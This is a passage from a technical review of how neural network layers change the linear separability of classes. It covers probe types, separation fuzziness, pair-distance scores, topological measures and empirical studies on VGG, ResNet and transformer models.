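Wei and colleagues give a condition under which separability is certain not to fall. Take the best boundary before the activation and the direction that points away from the target class, at right angles to the boundary. Using known limits on what the activation does to each number, compute how far along that direction any target picture could end up. Then compute the least distance that each competing picture must reach. If every competing picture that the boundary already excluded must end up beyond all the target pictures, it stays excluded. Any others that must end up beyond them are newly excluded, and R is the set of these. The theorem guarantees that

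s(after) ≥ s(before) + |R| / |A|.

With 40 target pictures and 8 newly excluded ones, s rises by at least 0.2. The paper also shows how to build a layer that achieves such a gain from pairs of weighted sums, g and −g. For every picture, each pair sums to zero before the activation and to the absolute value of g after a ReLU. This value can be large for the target class and near zero for the competing pictures. The three-point example works this way with g = x. If class 1 is the target, the ReLUs exclude all 50 class 0 pictures, and s rises from 0 to 1.

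In controlled tests, the exact gain was at least as large as the guaranteed gain in all 8,202 cases that met the condition for keeping earlier exclusions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a layer can improve separability without meeting it. The theorem also doesn't imply that training will find weights that meet it.

Wei and colleagues studied a vision transformer, a larger and different kind of network, trained to sort pictures into 200 classes. For each class, they searched for a boundary that completely separated its training pictures from those of all the other classes. In the first block, they found such boundaries for 7 classes before the nonlinear step and 177 after it. From the third block on, they found them for 177 classes both before and after the step. The increase in the first block fits the theory, but its size is uncertain because the search can miss a boundary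 that exists.

### Measurements in trained networks

In the trained digit classifier that Alain and Bengio probed in 2016, the linear probes' test error fell at every step except the weighted sums of the first dense layer. This may be because a dense layer with fewer outputs than inputs can lose linear separability when it computes its weighted sums.

The steps where the error fell are harder to explain. They include convolutions, which can't improve the best possible linear probe, so the gain there must come from the fitting. For example, the probe may have learned a better boundary from the same number of pictures. Test error describes a probe fitted to a limited sample, while usable information and the invariance theorem concern the best probe in the family.

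On ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99% to 31% with depth. It rose only once, from 76% to 77% at the eighth of the sixteen blocks, where the feature maps shrink from 28×28 to 14×14. Alain and Bengio reduced each map to a single number before fitting the probes, so the probe on the first block had 256 inputs and the one on the last had 2,048. Some of the improvement may be due to the extra inputs rather than to depth.

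The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is closer to the example network. They trained several small networks, some of them convolutional, to tell aeroplanes from cars on 2,000 pictures and tested them on 1,000 more. For every pair of one aeroplane and one car, they measured the distance between the two along a chosen direction, counting it as positive or negative depending on which came first. Their score is the absolute value of the sum of these distances, divided by the sum of their absolute values. It equals 1 if the two classes don't overlap along that direction. After a few passes through the data, the classes were in most cases more separable in the hidden layers than in the raw pictures, and more separable in layers nearer the output than in earlier ones.

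Finding the best direction for every layer after every pass would have taken too long, so Zhang and colleagues used the line joining the two class means. This weakens the comparison between layers. Two classes can be perfectly separable in some other direction and still score below 1, and a layer of weighted sums can raise the score just by stretching its input along the direction in which the classes differ. They also computed the score for the small networks on the same 2,000 pictures used for training, so the results don't show how separable new pictures would be.

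The same paper has evidence that depth alone doesn't make classes more separable. One of its networks was a deep belief network, whose layers first learn one at a time without labels. During that phase, the classes became less separable in every hidden layer than in the raw pictures, and accuracy stayed near 50%. Separability rose quickly once training with labels began.

Usable information can also fall during training. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) tracked a version of it across layers in a task with two yes-or-no decisions, one about colour and one about direction. Networks gained usable information about an irrelevant part of the input early in training and lost it later. This resembles the disputed compression phase, but it doesn't require a loss of Shannon information, just as the ReLU that moved class 1 to (2, 0) and (0, 2) removed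 a full bit of usable information without removing any Shannon information.

### Probing every operation in VGG networks

In *Towards an Understanding of Generalisation in Deep Learning*, Belcher (2025) separated the effects of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling by fitting a probe after each one. The thesis covers four VGG networks, which use the same operations as the example network but are much larger, with 11 to 19 layers of weights. Belcher started from versions pretrained on ImageNet and fitted the probes on two other datasets, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and Tiny ImageNet with 200.

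The test accuracy of linear probes rose gradually with depth in every network. On CIFAR-10, probes at the end of the convolutional part were about as accurate as the complete networks, which reached 82% to 83%. On Tiny ImageNet, probes at the same point reached 45% to 50%, compared with 56% to 59% for the complete networks.

With few exceptions, convolutions lowered the probe's accuracy on both training and test data, and ReLUs raised it, often by more than the preceding convolution had lowered it. Max pooling changed accuracy little, although it discards three quarters of the values. Belcher found the same difference between convolutions and ReLUs after reducing each feature map to one number.

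The ReLU results fit the theory, but the losses at convolutions have two possible explanations. Belcher points out that a convolution need not be invertible and may discard some of the information the probe was using. Or a linear probe could still have used that information, but the probe learned a worse boundary from the available pictures. This second explanation is plausible because the training accuracies quickly approached 100%. The training pictures were therefore already close to linearly separable in much of each network, and most of the later rise was in how well the boundary worked on new pictures. Differences in fitting could also explain why convolutions helped the probes in Alain and Bengio's digit classifier and hurt them here.

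Belcher then replaced the linear probes with two-layer ones, which can draw curved boundaries. If the networks first encoded label information in a form that no flat boundary could use, and only later converted it to one that a linear probe could use, the two-layer probes should have done much better than the linear ones on the intermediate layers. The two-layer probes that trained properly did little better, if at all. Belcher concluded that the networks don't encode the label in a more complex form in those layers.

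The training failures make that conclusion much less secure. Some early layers have no results for two-layer probes because the probes had too many weights for the available hardware. At other layers the probes ran but never did better than chance, particularly on Tiny ImageNet. Belcher found no clear reason for this. Size alone doesn't explain it, because probes on other layers of the same size learned normally.

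When a two-layer probe scores at chance on a layer where a linear probe does better, the optimisation has failed, and the score doesn't measure the label information in that layer. A two-layer probe with enough hidden ReLUs can reproduce any linear probe, since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, so the best two-layer probe has a cross-entropy no higher than that of the best linear one. The optimisation is not convex for two-layer probes, so even one that trained normally may have stopped short of the best. A small advantage over the linear probe could therefore understate the real difference.

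The missing early-layer results matter most for Belcher's conclusion. In the three-point example, a probe with two hidden ReLUs can recover the full bit from x while a logistic probe recovers none of it, but the two do equally well after the network's own ReLUs. If the VGG networks behave similarly, a two-layer probe would have its largest advantage at the early layers, where Belcher often couldn't train one.

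## How the two classes move apart from layer to layer

Probes can fail to train, as Belcher's two-layer probes did at several early layers. Researchers can avoid that risk by computing distances and spreads directly from the stored representations and their labels. These scores measure how the two classes are arranged. They are related to a probe's accuracy but can change when the accuracy doesn't.

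### Spread compared with distance

Separation fuzziness, written D, compares the variation within classes with the distance between their means. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, define it as

D = Tr(SSw·SSb⁺).

SSw is the average covariance matrix of the representations around their own class means. SSb is the covariance matrix of the class means around the overall mean. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The symbol ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which is used because SSb usually has no ordinary inverse. With two classes, SSb describes variation in only one direction.

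Suppose the two classes are balanced and share a covariance matrix Σ, and measure everything from the overall mean, so that the class means are δ and −δ. Then SSw = Σ and SSb = ½δδᵀ + ½(−δ)(−δ)ᵀ = δδᵀ. The pseudo-inverse of δδᵀ is δδᵀ/‖δ‖⁴, which gives

D = Tr(Σδδᵀ)/‖δ‖⁴ = δᵀΣδ/‖δ‖⁴.

The variance of each class along the line through the two means is s² = δᵀΣδ/‖δ‖², so D = s²/‖δ‖². Thus √D is the standard deviation along that line divided by half the distance between the means.

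If the classes are Gaussian, this gives a formula for a probe's accuracy. A probe that measures each picture's position along the line, with its threshold halfway between the means, makes a mistake when a picture lies more than ‖δ‖ from its own class's mean, towards the other class. The distance ‖δ‖ is 1/√D standard deviations, so the probe's accuracy is Φ(1/√D), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

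| D | Accuracy of the probe along the line | Expected mistakes on 1,000 test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 63% | 369 |
| 1 | 84% | 159 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 100% to many decimal places | 0 |

D falls about tenfold from each row to the next, while accuracy rises by 21 points, then 16, then less than 0.1. If the middle layer of the example network had D = 0.1 and the late layer had D = 0.01, the probes would almost certainly score the same, even though the late layer's classes would be about three times as tight relative to the distance between them.

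Even if the representations aren't Gaussian, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality limits the error of the halfway threshold to D/(1 + D) for two balanced classes. This limit is about 9% at D = 0.1 and 1% at D = 0.01. But a layer with a large D can still have an accurate linear probe, because the best flat boundary is often not perpendicular to the line between the means, for instance when noise is correlated across the representation's coordinates.

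The three-point example is an extreme case, because class 1 lies equally on both sides of class 0 and both means are 0. D grows without limit as two class means approach each other. But if they coincide exactly, as they do here, the pseudo-inverse of zero is zero and the formula returns D = 0, the value for perfect separation, so an experimenter should check for this. After the two ReLUs, the means differ and the two halves of class 1 vary only at right angles to the line between the means, so D is correctly 0.

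### A roughly constant factor per layer

He and Su trained networks of dense layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and computed D at every layer. On a logarithmic scale, D fell almost in a straight line. In nine networks, with 4, 8 or 20 layers and three training methods, the correlation between log D and depth was between −0.997 and −1.000. They call this the law of equi-separation:

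D at layer l ≈ ρˡ × D at the input.

In one 20-layer network, ρ was 0.818, so D halved about every three and a half layers. At that rate, D falls to about 2% of its starting value over 19 layers.

He and Su found this pattern under narrow conditions. They trained each network on 1,000 pictures shrunk to 10×10 pixels and computed D on those same pictures. On test pictures they found only a fuzzy version of the pattern. Before training, D could even rise with depth, and in the 20-layer network the straight line appeared only after about 100 passes through the data. Without batch normalization, a step that rescales each number using its mean and spread over a batch of pictures, the line was often unclear even when training succeeded. He and Su also tried several learning rates for each network and kept the one whose final result fitted the law best, so the correlations describe selected networks.

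The law fitted convolutional networks less well. It depended on a balance of filter size, number of channels, pooling and image size, and He and Su suggest that such networks may need a different measure. In residual networks, the law held from block to block rather than from layer to layer, and it was weaker in ResNet18 than in shallower ones. It didn't appear in the only two-class task they report, which used BERT, a language model, to sort sentences by sentiment.

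The law would be hard to test on the example network even if it held, because the input and three hidden representations give only four points, and many falling curves look straight when plotted at four points. The value 0.818 doesn't apply to this network, because ρ depends on network depth, the data and the length of training.

### A score based on pairs of pictures

Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, measured class separation with distances between pairs of pictures. Their score, the generalized discrimination value or GDV, starts by standardising each number in the representation and halving it. With two classes and n numbers per picture, it is then

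GDV = (average distance within classes − average distance between classes)/√n.

The score is about 0 if the labels are random and reaches −1 for well-separated clusters. Dividing by √n makes layers of different widths easier to compare.

They trained networks with 15 dense layers, each at most 256 numbers wide, and computed the score on test pictures. In every dataset, the score fell quickly over about five layers, then fell more slowly or levelled off. The quick fall began at once on handwritten digits, after two layers on Fashion-MNIST, and after five on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Before the quick fall began on the latter two datasets, the score stayed level or rose slightly. A convolutional network with 15 layers also went through three phases on the digits.

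This doesn't match the steady fall in D. The two teams used different scores, and one measured training images while the other measured test images, so the networks may have behaved similarly. The teams also disagree about depth. On CIFAR-10, Schilling and colleagues found that networks with 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers all followed the same curve, whereas He and Su's ρ changed with depth. If the shared curve is right, a three-layer network on a hard task ends before the quick fall begins, which would explain its flat GDV curve.

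Small changes in GDV are weak evidence of changes in linear separability. Schilling and colleagues multiplied 10,000 artificial datasets by random matrices and found that the score changed by up to about 0.1 in either direction, although the average score was only −0.115. A random square matrix is almost always invertible, so multiplying by it leaves linear separability unchanged. In the three-point example, GDV is already −0.35 for x alone, where a logistic probe can't use any of the label information, and improves only to −0.53 after the two ReLUs, where the probe can use all of it.

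The team prefers GDV to accuracy partly because they think adding and training a classifier at a hidden layer would disturb the network. That objection doesn't apply to a probe trained on frozen representations, but GDV still has the advantage of not depending on how well a probe was trained.

### Compact classes and separable classes

An invertible layer of weighted sums can change D a lot, even though it can't change linear separability. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, each with class means at +1 and −1. Within each class the two numbers vary independently, the first with variance 0.1 and the second with variance 10. Then D = (0.1 + 10)/4 ≈ 2.5, and the probe along the line between the means reaches 74% accuracy. The best linear probe relies mostly on the first number and reaches 99.9%.

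If the next layer multiplies the second number by 0.1, its means move to ±0.1 and its variance falls to 0.1. D drops to 0.10. The probe along the line now gets 99.9%, and the best linear probe still gets 99.9%. The layer has made the classes more compact relative to the distance between them without making any new boundary possible.

The Fisher ratio, Tr(SSw⁻¹·SSb), is a related measure that such rescaling doesn't change. It inverts the within-class matrix instead of the between-class one. With two balanced classes it equals δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, which is 10.1 both before and after the second layer. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (Zarka, Guth and Mallat, 2020) proves that a layer that a linear map can undo never lowers the Fisher ratio or raises the error of the best linear classifier. An invertible linear layer and its inverse both meet this condition, so the layer can't change the ratio.

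Whole networks can compress classes in this way. A deep linear network is a stack of weighted sums with no ReLUs, so it computes nothing that a single layer couldn't. Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks*, nevertheless proved that, under certain conditions, its classes get more compact by at least a fixed factor per layer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, added a lower limit to that factor and relaxed some of the conditions. Both papers use the measure

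C = Tr(SSw)/Tr(SSb),

which counts the variation within classes in every direction, while D for two classes counts only the variation along the line between the means. In the 32-number late layer of the example network, C would be 32 times D if the variation were the same in all directions.

The reason for the constant factor is easiest to follow when the training inputs all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. With n inputs per class, the network as a whole has to stretch the directions of the class means by √n to produce the right labels. Training tends to share this stretching equally among the L layers, so each multiplies those directions by n^(1/(2L)). Most other directions keep the small scale ε of the starting weights. C compares squared lengths, so each layer multiplies it by about

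ε²/n^(1/L).

Wang and colleagues trained a six-layer linear network on three classes of ten artificial inputs, with ε = 0.3. The formula gives a factor of about 0.06 per layer, and the measured values lay between the limits in their theorem. Yaras and colleagues saw a geometric fall at depths of 6, 8 and 10, in both linear and ReLU networks. But they used five classes and ε = 0.5, and their theorem requires ε below 0.4 for five classes, so it does not cover their experiment.

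The theory also requires each input to contain at least as many numbers as there are training inputs, so the classes are linearly separable from the start and the layers only have to compress them. Wang and colleagues argue that the later layers of ordinary networks are in a similar position. On CIFAR-10, they compared an eight-layer ReLU network with one that had three ReLU layers followed by five linear ones. In both, linear probes soon reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training images and then levelled off, while C kept falling. The layers where probe accuracy was flat were therefore still changing how the classes were arranged.

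Wang and colleagues started with two ReLU layers and found that test accuracy improved as they added linear layers. These extra layers can't make any new boundary possible, so they must help by changing which weights training finds.

Neural collapse is the extreme form of compression. Late in training, the last-layer representations of all training pictures in a class become nearly identical, and the class means spread as far apart as possible. With two classes, the last layer contains two tight clusters on opposite sides of their centre. In He and Su's 20-layer network, the regular fall in D was visible after 100 passes through the data, but D at the last layer kept changing until after 400.

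Nonlinear steps can separate class means that start out equal, as well as compress. Zarka and colleagues consider classes whose filter responses have a mean of zero but differ in strength. For example, a filter might respond positively to edges with one direction of contrast and negatively to the reverse. If its responses are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in one class and 3 in the other, both means are zero, but after a ReLU they are about 0.4 and 1.2.

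The team compared this with soft-thresholding, which moves every response towards zero by a fixed amount and mainly reduces the variation within classes. On handwritten digits, a linear classifier had an error rate of 7.4% on the pixels and 1.3% to 1.4% after one layer of either kind. On CIFAR-10, its error rate fell from 60.5% to 34.8% with soft-thresholding and to 26.5% with a thresholded ReLU. Zarka and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the position of the objects. The digits are centred, so the average 3 already differs from the average 7, but the objects in CIFAR-10 can appear anywhere, which makes the class averages nearly the same. A set of lion pictures would probably be more like CIFAR-10, with a large D at the input.

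Even the Fisher ratio doesn't reliably rank layers by error. On CIFAR-10, a representation built from fixed wavelet filters had a ratio of 12 and an error of 27.7%, while soft-thresholding had a ratio of 13 and a higher error.

### Pieces, loops and cavities

A class can also consist of several clusters, or surround the other class, and average distances may not reveal this. Betti numbers describe such shapes by the number of separate pieces (β₀), loops (β₁) and enclosed cavities (β₂). A solid ball has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), a hollow sphere (1, 0, 1) and a solid ring (1, 1, 0).

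To give a finite set of pictures a shape, researchers have to treat each picture as a point and choose which points to join. They usually join points that are closer together than some chosen distance and fill in the gaps between them. If that distance is very small, every picture is a separate piece, and if it is very large, all the pictures form a single piece.

In *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) tracked Betti numbers through networks trained on two-class tasks. They built three artificial datasets with complicated shapes: nine discs set into the holes of a larger disc, nine pairs of linked rings, and nine sets of nested shells. For each design, they trained at least 30 networks until the networks classified every training point correctly and made almost no errors on new points. They computed Betti numbers more than 10,000 times.

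Each class usually ended as a single piece with no loops or cavities. ReLU networks simplified the shapes fastest, while tanh networks were slowest and occasionally made the shapes more complex along the way. Most of the simplification happened in the later layers, and in shallower networks it was even more concentrated in the last ones. The loops of the linked rings lasted the longest.

Naitzat and colleagues explain the difference between ReLU and tanh by whether each can merge different values. A ReLU sends all negative numbers to zero, so it can join separate pieces. In exact arithmetic tanh never sends two different numbers to the same value, so they attribute its effect on Betti numbers to rounding. The effect could also come from the final weights, which reduced 15 or more numbers to two and can merge pieces without any rounding. It could also come from how Naitzat and colleagues decided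 which points to join. They used nearest neighbours, which can change when a layer merely stretches the data.

The same paper includes one test on real images, in which networks separated handwritten zeros from all other digits. The team first reduced each picture to 50 numbers, then trained networks with ten layers of ten neurons. They added up the Betti numbers of the zeros at three scales. At the finest scale the totals were:

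| Activation | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 525 | 408 | 356 | 266 | 145 | 9 |
| Leaky ReLU | 525 | 340 | 182 | 108 | 16 | 1 |
| ReLU | 525 | 199 | 106 | 27 | 6 | 1 |

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. The activations rank in the same order as on the artificial data, but the timing differs. The largest drop in the ReLU network came at the first layer. At the coarsest scale, the pictures of zeros formed a single piece from the input onwards, so the ReLU network had nothing to simplify. Many of the 525 features at the finest scale may be gaps between sampled pictures rather than real divisions among zeros. The evidence that topology changes late therefore comes mainly from the artificial shapes.

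Making the classes' shapes simpler is also different from making the classes linearly separable. In the three-point example, class 1 has two pieces both before and after the ReLUs, but a flat boundary can separate the classes only afterwards. Similarly, two rings have the same Betti numbers whether they lie side by side or are linked, but a flat boundary can separate them only when they lie side by side.

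### Classes that pass through each other

The linking number distinguishes these two cases. It counts how many times one closed curve winds through another, and is 0 for rings side by side and 1 or −1 for a simple link. Ren and Lim (2026) prove in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* that some networks can never make linked classes linearly separable, however many layers they have. The theorem covers networks with d inputs, at most d units in every layer, and monotonic activations such as ReLU or tanh.

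The proof tracks the linking number through the layers. An invertible weighted sum can change only the sign of this number. A ReLU can be replaced by a gradual movement of all the points, and two points that meet during this movement also coincide at the end. So if the classes don't intersect after the ReLU, they never met during the movement and are still linked. A weighted sum that isn't invertible flattens the space and forces linked classes to intersect, and no later layer can separate them.

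With d = 1, this is easy to check by hand. A chain of single ReLUs preserves or reverses the order of numbers, except that it can make different numbers equal. In the three-point example, class 0 starts between the two halves of class 1, so no threshold can separate the classes. Two ReLUs side by side solve the problem because the layer then has two numbers, and an extra dimension also removes the barrier in general. Folding can also remove it, by laying the two halves of an axis on top of each other. Ren and Lim point out that a ReLU can only bend a line, while a skip connection allows a fold, since x + 2ReLU(−x) = |x|.

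They tested the theorem on two thick interlocking rings, using layers of three units and 30 random starts for each depth. Plain ReLU networks never classified more than 92.8% of new points correctly. With skip connections, the best run reached 100% at every depth from 3 to 8 layers. The average accuracy of plain ReLU networks fell from 84% with 3 layers to 50% with 20, so poor training also contributed to their errors.

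Evidence from photographs is weaker. Ren and Lim reduced each CIFAR-10 picture to three numbers and searched for linked loops between pairs of classes. They found links between deer and dogs in 91% of runs, but between frogs and ships in only 18%. They then trained two-class convolutional networks with no layer wider than the input. On deer and dogs, the best activation function that could fold reached 90.8% accuracy, compared with 89.6% for the best one that couldn't. On frogs and ships the gap was 0.1 points, though accuracy was almost 98%, which left less room for a difference. Ren and Lim call the evidence correlational, and links between the three-number summaries may not exist in the full pictures.

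The theorem doesn't limit the example network, because its first convolution widens the representation far beyond the one extra dimension it would need.

### A late jump in VGG-16

Some studies find that class information emerges suddenly instead of layer by layer. In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues studied VGG-16, the same type of network that Belcher probed. They sampled 250 units (single numbers in a representation) from each layer and estimated how much information each unit carried about a picture's category. The average stayed low for about half the network's depth, rose smoothly in the last convolutional layers and then jumped in the dense layers. A network with random weights showed no such trend.

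They also fitted linear classifiers to groups of 100 units, using ten categories. Accuracy rose with depth in the second half of the convolutional layers. In the first half, classifiers fitted to the trained network were about as accurate as those fitted to the random one, and both did better than chance.

Early layers carried information about other features. Information about contrast peaked at the third convolutional layer and information about edge direction at the fifth, and both then declined. To test whether training caused the decline, Muratore and colleagues kept the trained weights up to a certain layer and used random ones after it. Contrast information then rose through the remaining convolutional layers, so the trained later layers must have been removing it from single units. Brightness and contrast vary between pictures of the same object, so removing information about them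 would be one way to make a class more compact.

The late jump is partly a result of measuring so few units. Each unit in VGG-16's first layer depends on a 3×3 patch of the picture, which is hardly enough to tell whether the picture contains a dog, and a hundred units are a tiny part of a layer with about 3.2 million. When Belcher fitted linear probes to entire layers of VGG networks, accuracy rose gradually. Muratore and colleagues also note that the data processing inequality does not apply to single units, because a later unit can combine information spread over many earlier ones.

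Accuracy can also jump between two layers when D falls by the same factor at every layer. If D fell tenfold at each layer, from 100 to 10, 1 and 0.1, the Gaussian formula would give accuracies of 54%, 62%, 84% and 99.9%. The largest gain would come between the second and third of these layers.

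## How the kind of probe changes the answer

Two experimenters can probe the same layers of the same network with the same pictures and get layer curves of different shapes. Even if both use linear probes and neither makes a mistake, one curve can rise at a layer where the other stays flat.

### Correlated noise

Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so δ = (1, 0). Within each class, both numbers are Gaussian with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99. Only the mean of x₁ differs between the classes. The other number, x₂, is pure noise, but its noise is nearly the same as the noise in x₁.

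A difference-of-means probe projects each picture onto the line between the class means and sets its threshold halfway between them. Here it uses only x₁. Each class mean is one standard deviation from the threshold, so the probe classifies Φ(1) ≈ 84% of pictures correctly.

A logistic probe can use x₂ to cancel the noise. For two balanced Gaussian classes with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best flat boundary has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, which here is proportional to (1, −0.99). The probe therefore computes x₁ − 0.99x₂. The class means of this quantity are still 1 and −1, but its variance within each class is only

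1 + 0.99² − 2 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199.

The standard deviation is 0.14, so each mean is about seven standard deviations from the threshold. The probe misclassifies fewer than one picture in a trillion.

Now suppose the next layer outputs u = x₁ − 0.99x₂ and v = x₂. These two numbers are uncorrelated, and the class means are still (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The difference-of-means probe now uses only u, and its accuracy rises from 84% to almost 100%, while the logistic probe's accuracy stays at almost 100%. Separation fuzziness falls from 1 to 0.02, consistent with the rise. An experimenter who saw only the difference-of-means accuracies might conclude that the later layer had computed the label, although it only subtracted a multiple of x₂ from x₁.

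### Five kinds of probe

A difference-of-means probe requires only the two class means, so it is quick to compute and has no settings to choose. It fails when the noise is correlated or when the class means coincide.

Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) both fit a flat boundary. Logistic regression penalises every training picture at least slightly, while an SVM doesn't penalise pictures that are on the correct side and well clear of the boundary. An SVM doesn't output probabilities, so computing its cross-entropy requires an extra step. Both probes fail when one class lies on two sides of the other, as in the three-point example, where class 0 is at 0 and class 1 is at −1 and +1.

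A kernel probe replaces a picture's numbers with its similarities to the training pictures. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2σ²),

which is 1 for identical representations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how fast it falls. The probe takes a weighted sum of these similarities, so fitting it is still a convex problem, but its boundary can curve. In the three-point example with σ = 1, the similarity to a picture at 0 is 1 for class 0 and 0.61 for both halves of class 1, so a single threshold separates the classes.

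Kernel probes fail when the classes alternate too finely for the training pictures to capture. Suppose a layer outputs 20 numbers that are each 0 or 1, and the label depends on whether the count of ones is odd. These numbers determine the label, but flipping any one of them reverses it. With 2,000 training pictures covering less than 0.2% of the roughly one million possible patterns, a Gaussian kernel probe would do little better than guessing.

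A nearest-neighbour probe gives each picture the most common label among the k closest training pictures. It has no weights to fit, and with enough pictures it can represent a boundary of almost any shape. It does badly when much of the variation between pictures is unrelated to the label. Suppose each picture is represented by 1,001 numbers. One is always 1 for label 1 and −1 for label 0, and the other 1,000 are independent noise with a variance of 1. The squared distance between two pictures averages 2,000 if they share a label and 2,004 if they don't, with a standard deviation of about 90. With 2,000 training pictures, the nearest one has the right label only about 55% of the time. A difference-of-means probe fitted to the same pictures is right about 92% of the time, because averaging removes most of the noise.

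The fifth kind is a small neural network with one or two hidden layers. If it has a single hidden layer of H ReLUs, its output bends at most H times along any straight line, so its prediction can switch at most H + 1 times, and it fails on classes that alternate more often. Training can also fail to find the best weights, which probably happened to some of Belcher's two-layer probes.

| Probe | Three-point example | Correlated noise | Geometry that makes it fail |
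|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | 75% at best | 84% | Noise shared between numbers, or class means that coincide |
| Logistic regression or linear SVM | 75% at best | nearly 100% | One class on both sides of the other |
| Gaussian kernel | 100% | nearly 100% | Classes that alternate too finely for the number of training pictures |
| Nearest neighbour | 100% | nearly 100% | Many irrelevant numbers with large variation |
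| Small neural network | 100% | nearly 100% | More alternations than its hidden units can follow |

Comparing two probes on the same layer can help describe its geometry. If logistic regression beats the difference of means by a wide margin, the best boundary is not perpendicular to the line between the means. If a kernel probe beats logistic regression, the best boundary is probably curved.

### Early work with kernels and neighbours

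Researchers used kernels on hidden layers before Alain and Bengio made linear probes popular. *Layer-wise analysis of deep networks with Gaussian kernels* (Montavon, Müller and Braun, 2010) found that deep networks built progressively better representations from layer to layer. *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks* (Montavon, Braun and Müller, 2011) developed the method further. Alain and Bengio say it has a similar starting point to their own work but that their analysis is very different.

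The method computes the Gaussian similarities between pictures at one layer, finds the d directions in which the pictures vary most according to those similarities, and fits a linear classifier to these d numbers. Repeating this for different values of d gives a curve of scores for each layer. d must be limited because a Gaussian kernel with enough directions can fit any labels on the training pictures. In small convolutional networks, on subsets of 10,000 handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs, the classifier performed well with a smaller d at deeper layers.

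A layer can lower d without making a new boundary possible. With a very wide kernel, the method is close to ordinary principal component analysis, which ranks directions by their variance. In the correlated-noise example, the direction of greatest variance gives only 73% accuracy, and both directions together give almost 100%. The label information is there from the start, but much of it lies in a direction with little variance.

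In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) used nearest-neighbour probes to study individual pictures. They put a probe with k = 30 at the input, after various layers and at the output. A picture's prediction depth is the earliest point from which every probe's prediction matches the network's final prediction. For example, if the network predicts "lion" and the probes at the input, early, middle and late layers predict "no lion", "lion", "no lion" and "lion", the picture's prediction depth is at the late layer.

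The experiments used ResNet18, VGG16 and a network with seven dense hidden layers. In ResNet18, average prediction depth was lowest on Fashion-MNIST and increased in order across photographs of house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Predictions tended to settle in early layers for typical examples of a class and in later layers for mislabelled or visually confusing pictures. Across 250 networks trained on different subsets of the data, predictions that settled early were also more often correct and varied less between networks.

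This suggests that one reason for a flat layer curve on an easy two-class task may be that most pictures settle at the first layer or even at the input, leaving only a few difficult ones to change the score. Plotting the distribution of prediction depths would show those few pictures, which an average hides. But prediction depth uses the network's own answer instead of the true label, so a picture the network confidently misclassifies can have a low depth. Prediction depth also relies on nearest neighbours, and irrelevant variation can give a picture the wrong neighbours at an early layer even when a flat boundary already separates its class there.

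The choice of probe doesn't always matter much. Baldock and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Cohen and colleagues in which SVM, nearest-neighbour and logistic probes had similar accuracy. In *Evaluation of Dataflow through layers of Deep Neural Networks*, Kalhor, Saffar and colleagues (2019) measured the share of pictures whose nearest neighbour has the same label. They report that this share was almost equal to the rate of correct classification through the layers, particularly where the share was rising. For two balanced classes with random labels, the share would be about 50%.

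### Gorillas and textures

Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, found the same kind of gap between probes as in the correlated-noise example. They studied a vision transformer trained to recognise individual gorillas from camera-trap pictures. At every layer, they fitted probes to predict the animal's sex, a two-class label that the transformer's training did not use. No gorilla appeared in both the training and test pictures.

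Each probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that a random picture from one class gets a higher score than a random picture from the other. Guessing gives 0.5. Logistic regression and a linear SVM did nearly as well as each other at every layer and peaked at 0.91, while the difference of means peaked at 0.77. If both classes were Gaussian with equal spread, these figures would correspond to accuracies of about 83% and 70%.

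In the second half of the network, the logistic and SVM probes also had nearly the same weights, up to scale. Changing the strength of the logistic probe's penalty moved the AUROC there by only 0.008 on average. So the result depended much more on whether the probe fitted a boundary or subtracted two averages than on which of the two fitted probes was used. Either correlated noise or a few numbers with large, irrelevant variation would explain the gap. The result comes from a large network and only 21 test gorillas with a usable sex label, although each had many pictures.

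The evidence on linear and nonlinear measures is harder to interpret. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* used three algorithms to generate synthetic versions of each of 5,640 natural textures in 47 categories. Linear probes trained on the natural textures failed to recognise the categories of the synthetic ones.

The paper also used information imbalance, a measure that needs no labels. It is based on each picture's nearest neighbour in one set of representations and how close the corresponding picture is in the other set. Scores range from near 0, when neighbours in one set predict neighbours in the other, to near 1, when they don't. In the transformer CLIP, natural textures and the two more realistic kinds of synthetic texture scored 0.1 or less against one another. Two other transformers showed the same pattern, but in the convolutional network VGG-19 the scores were around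 0.9.

The paper concludes that information imbalance can capture the relationship between natural and synthetic textures because it is nonlinear, while a linear classifier can't. But the linear probes' failure to transfer from natural to synthetic textures doesn't show that the relationship is nonlinear, because a constant shift in the representations could also cause it. If generating a synthetic texture added 10 to every number in its representation, neighbours within the synthetic set would stay the same, so information imbalance would not change. The probes could fail, though, because the whole set would have moved relative to the boundaries they learned from the natural textures. A linear probe trained on the synthetic set would still work.

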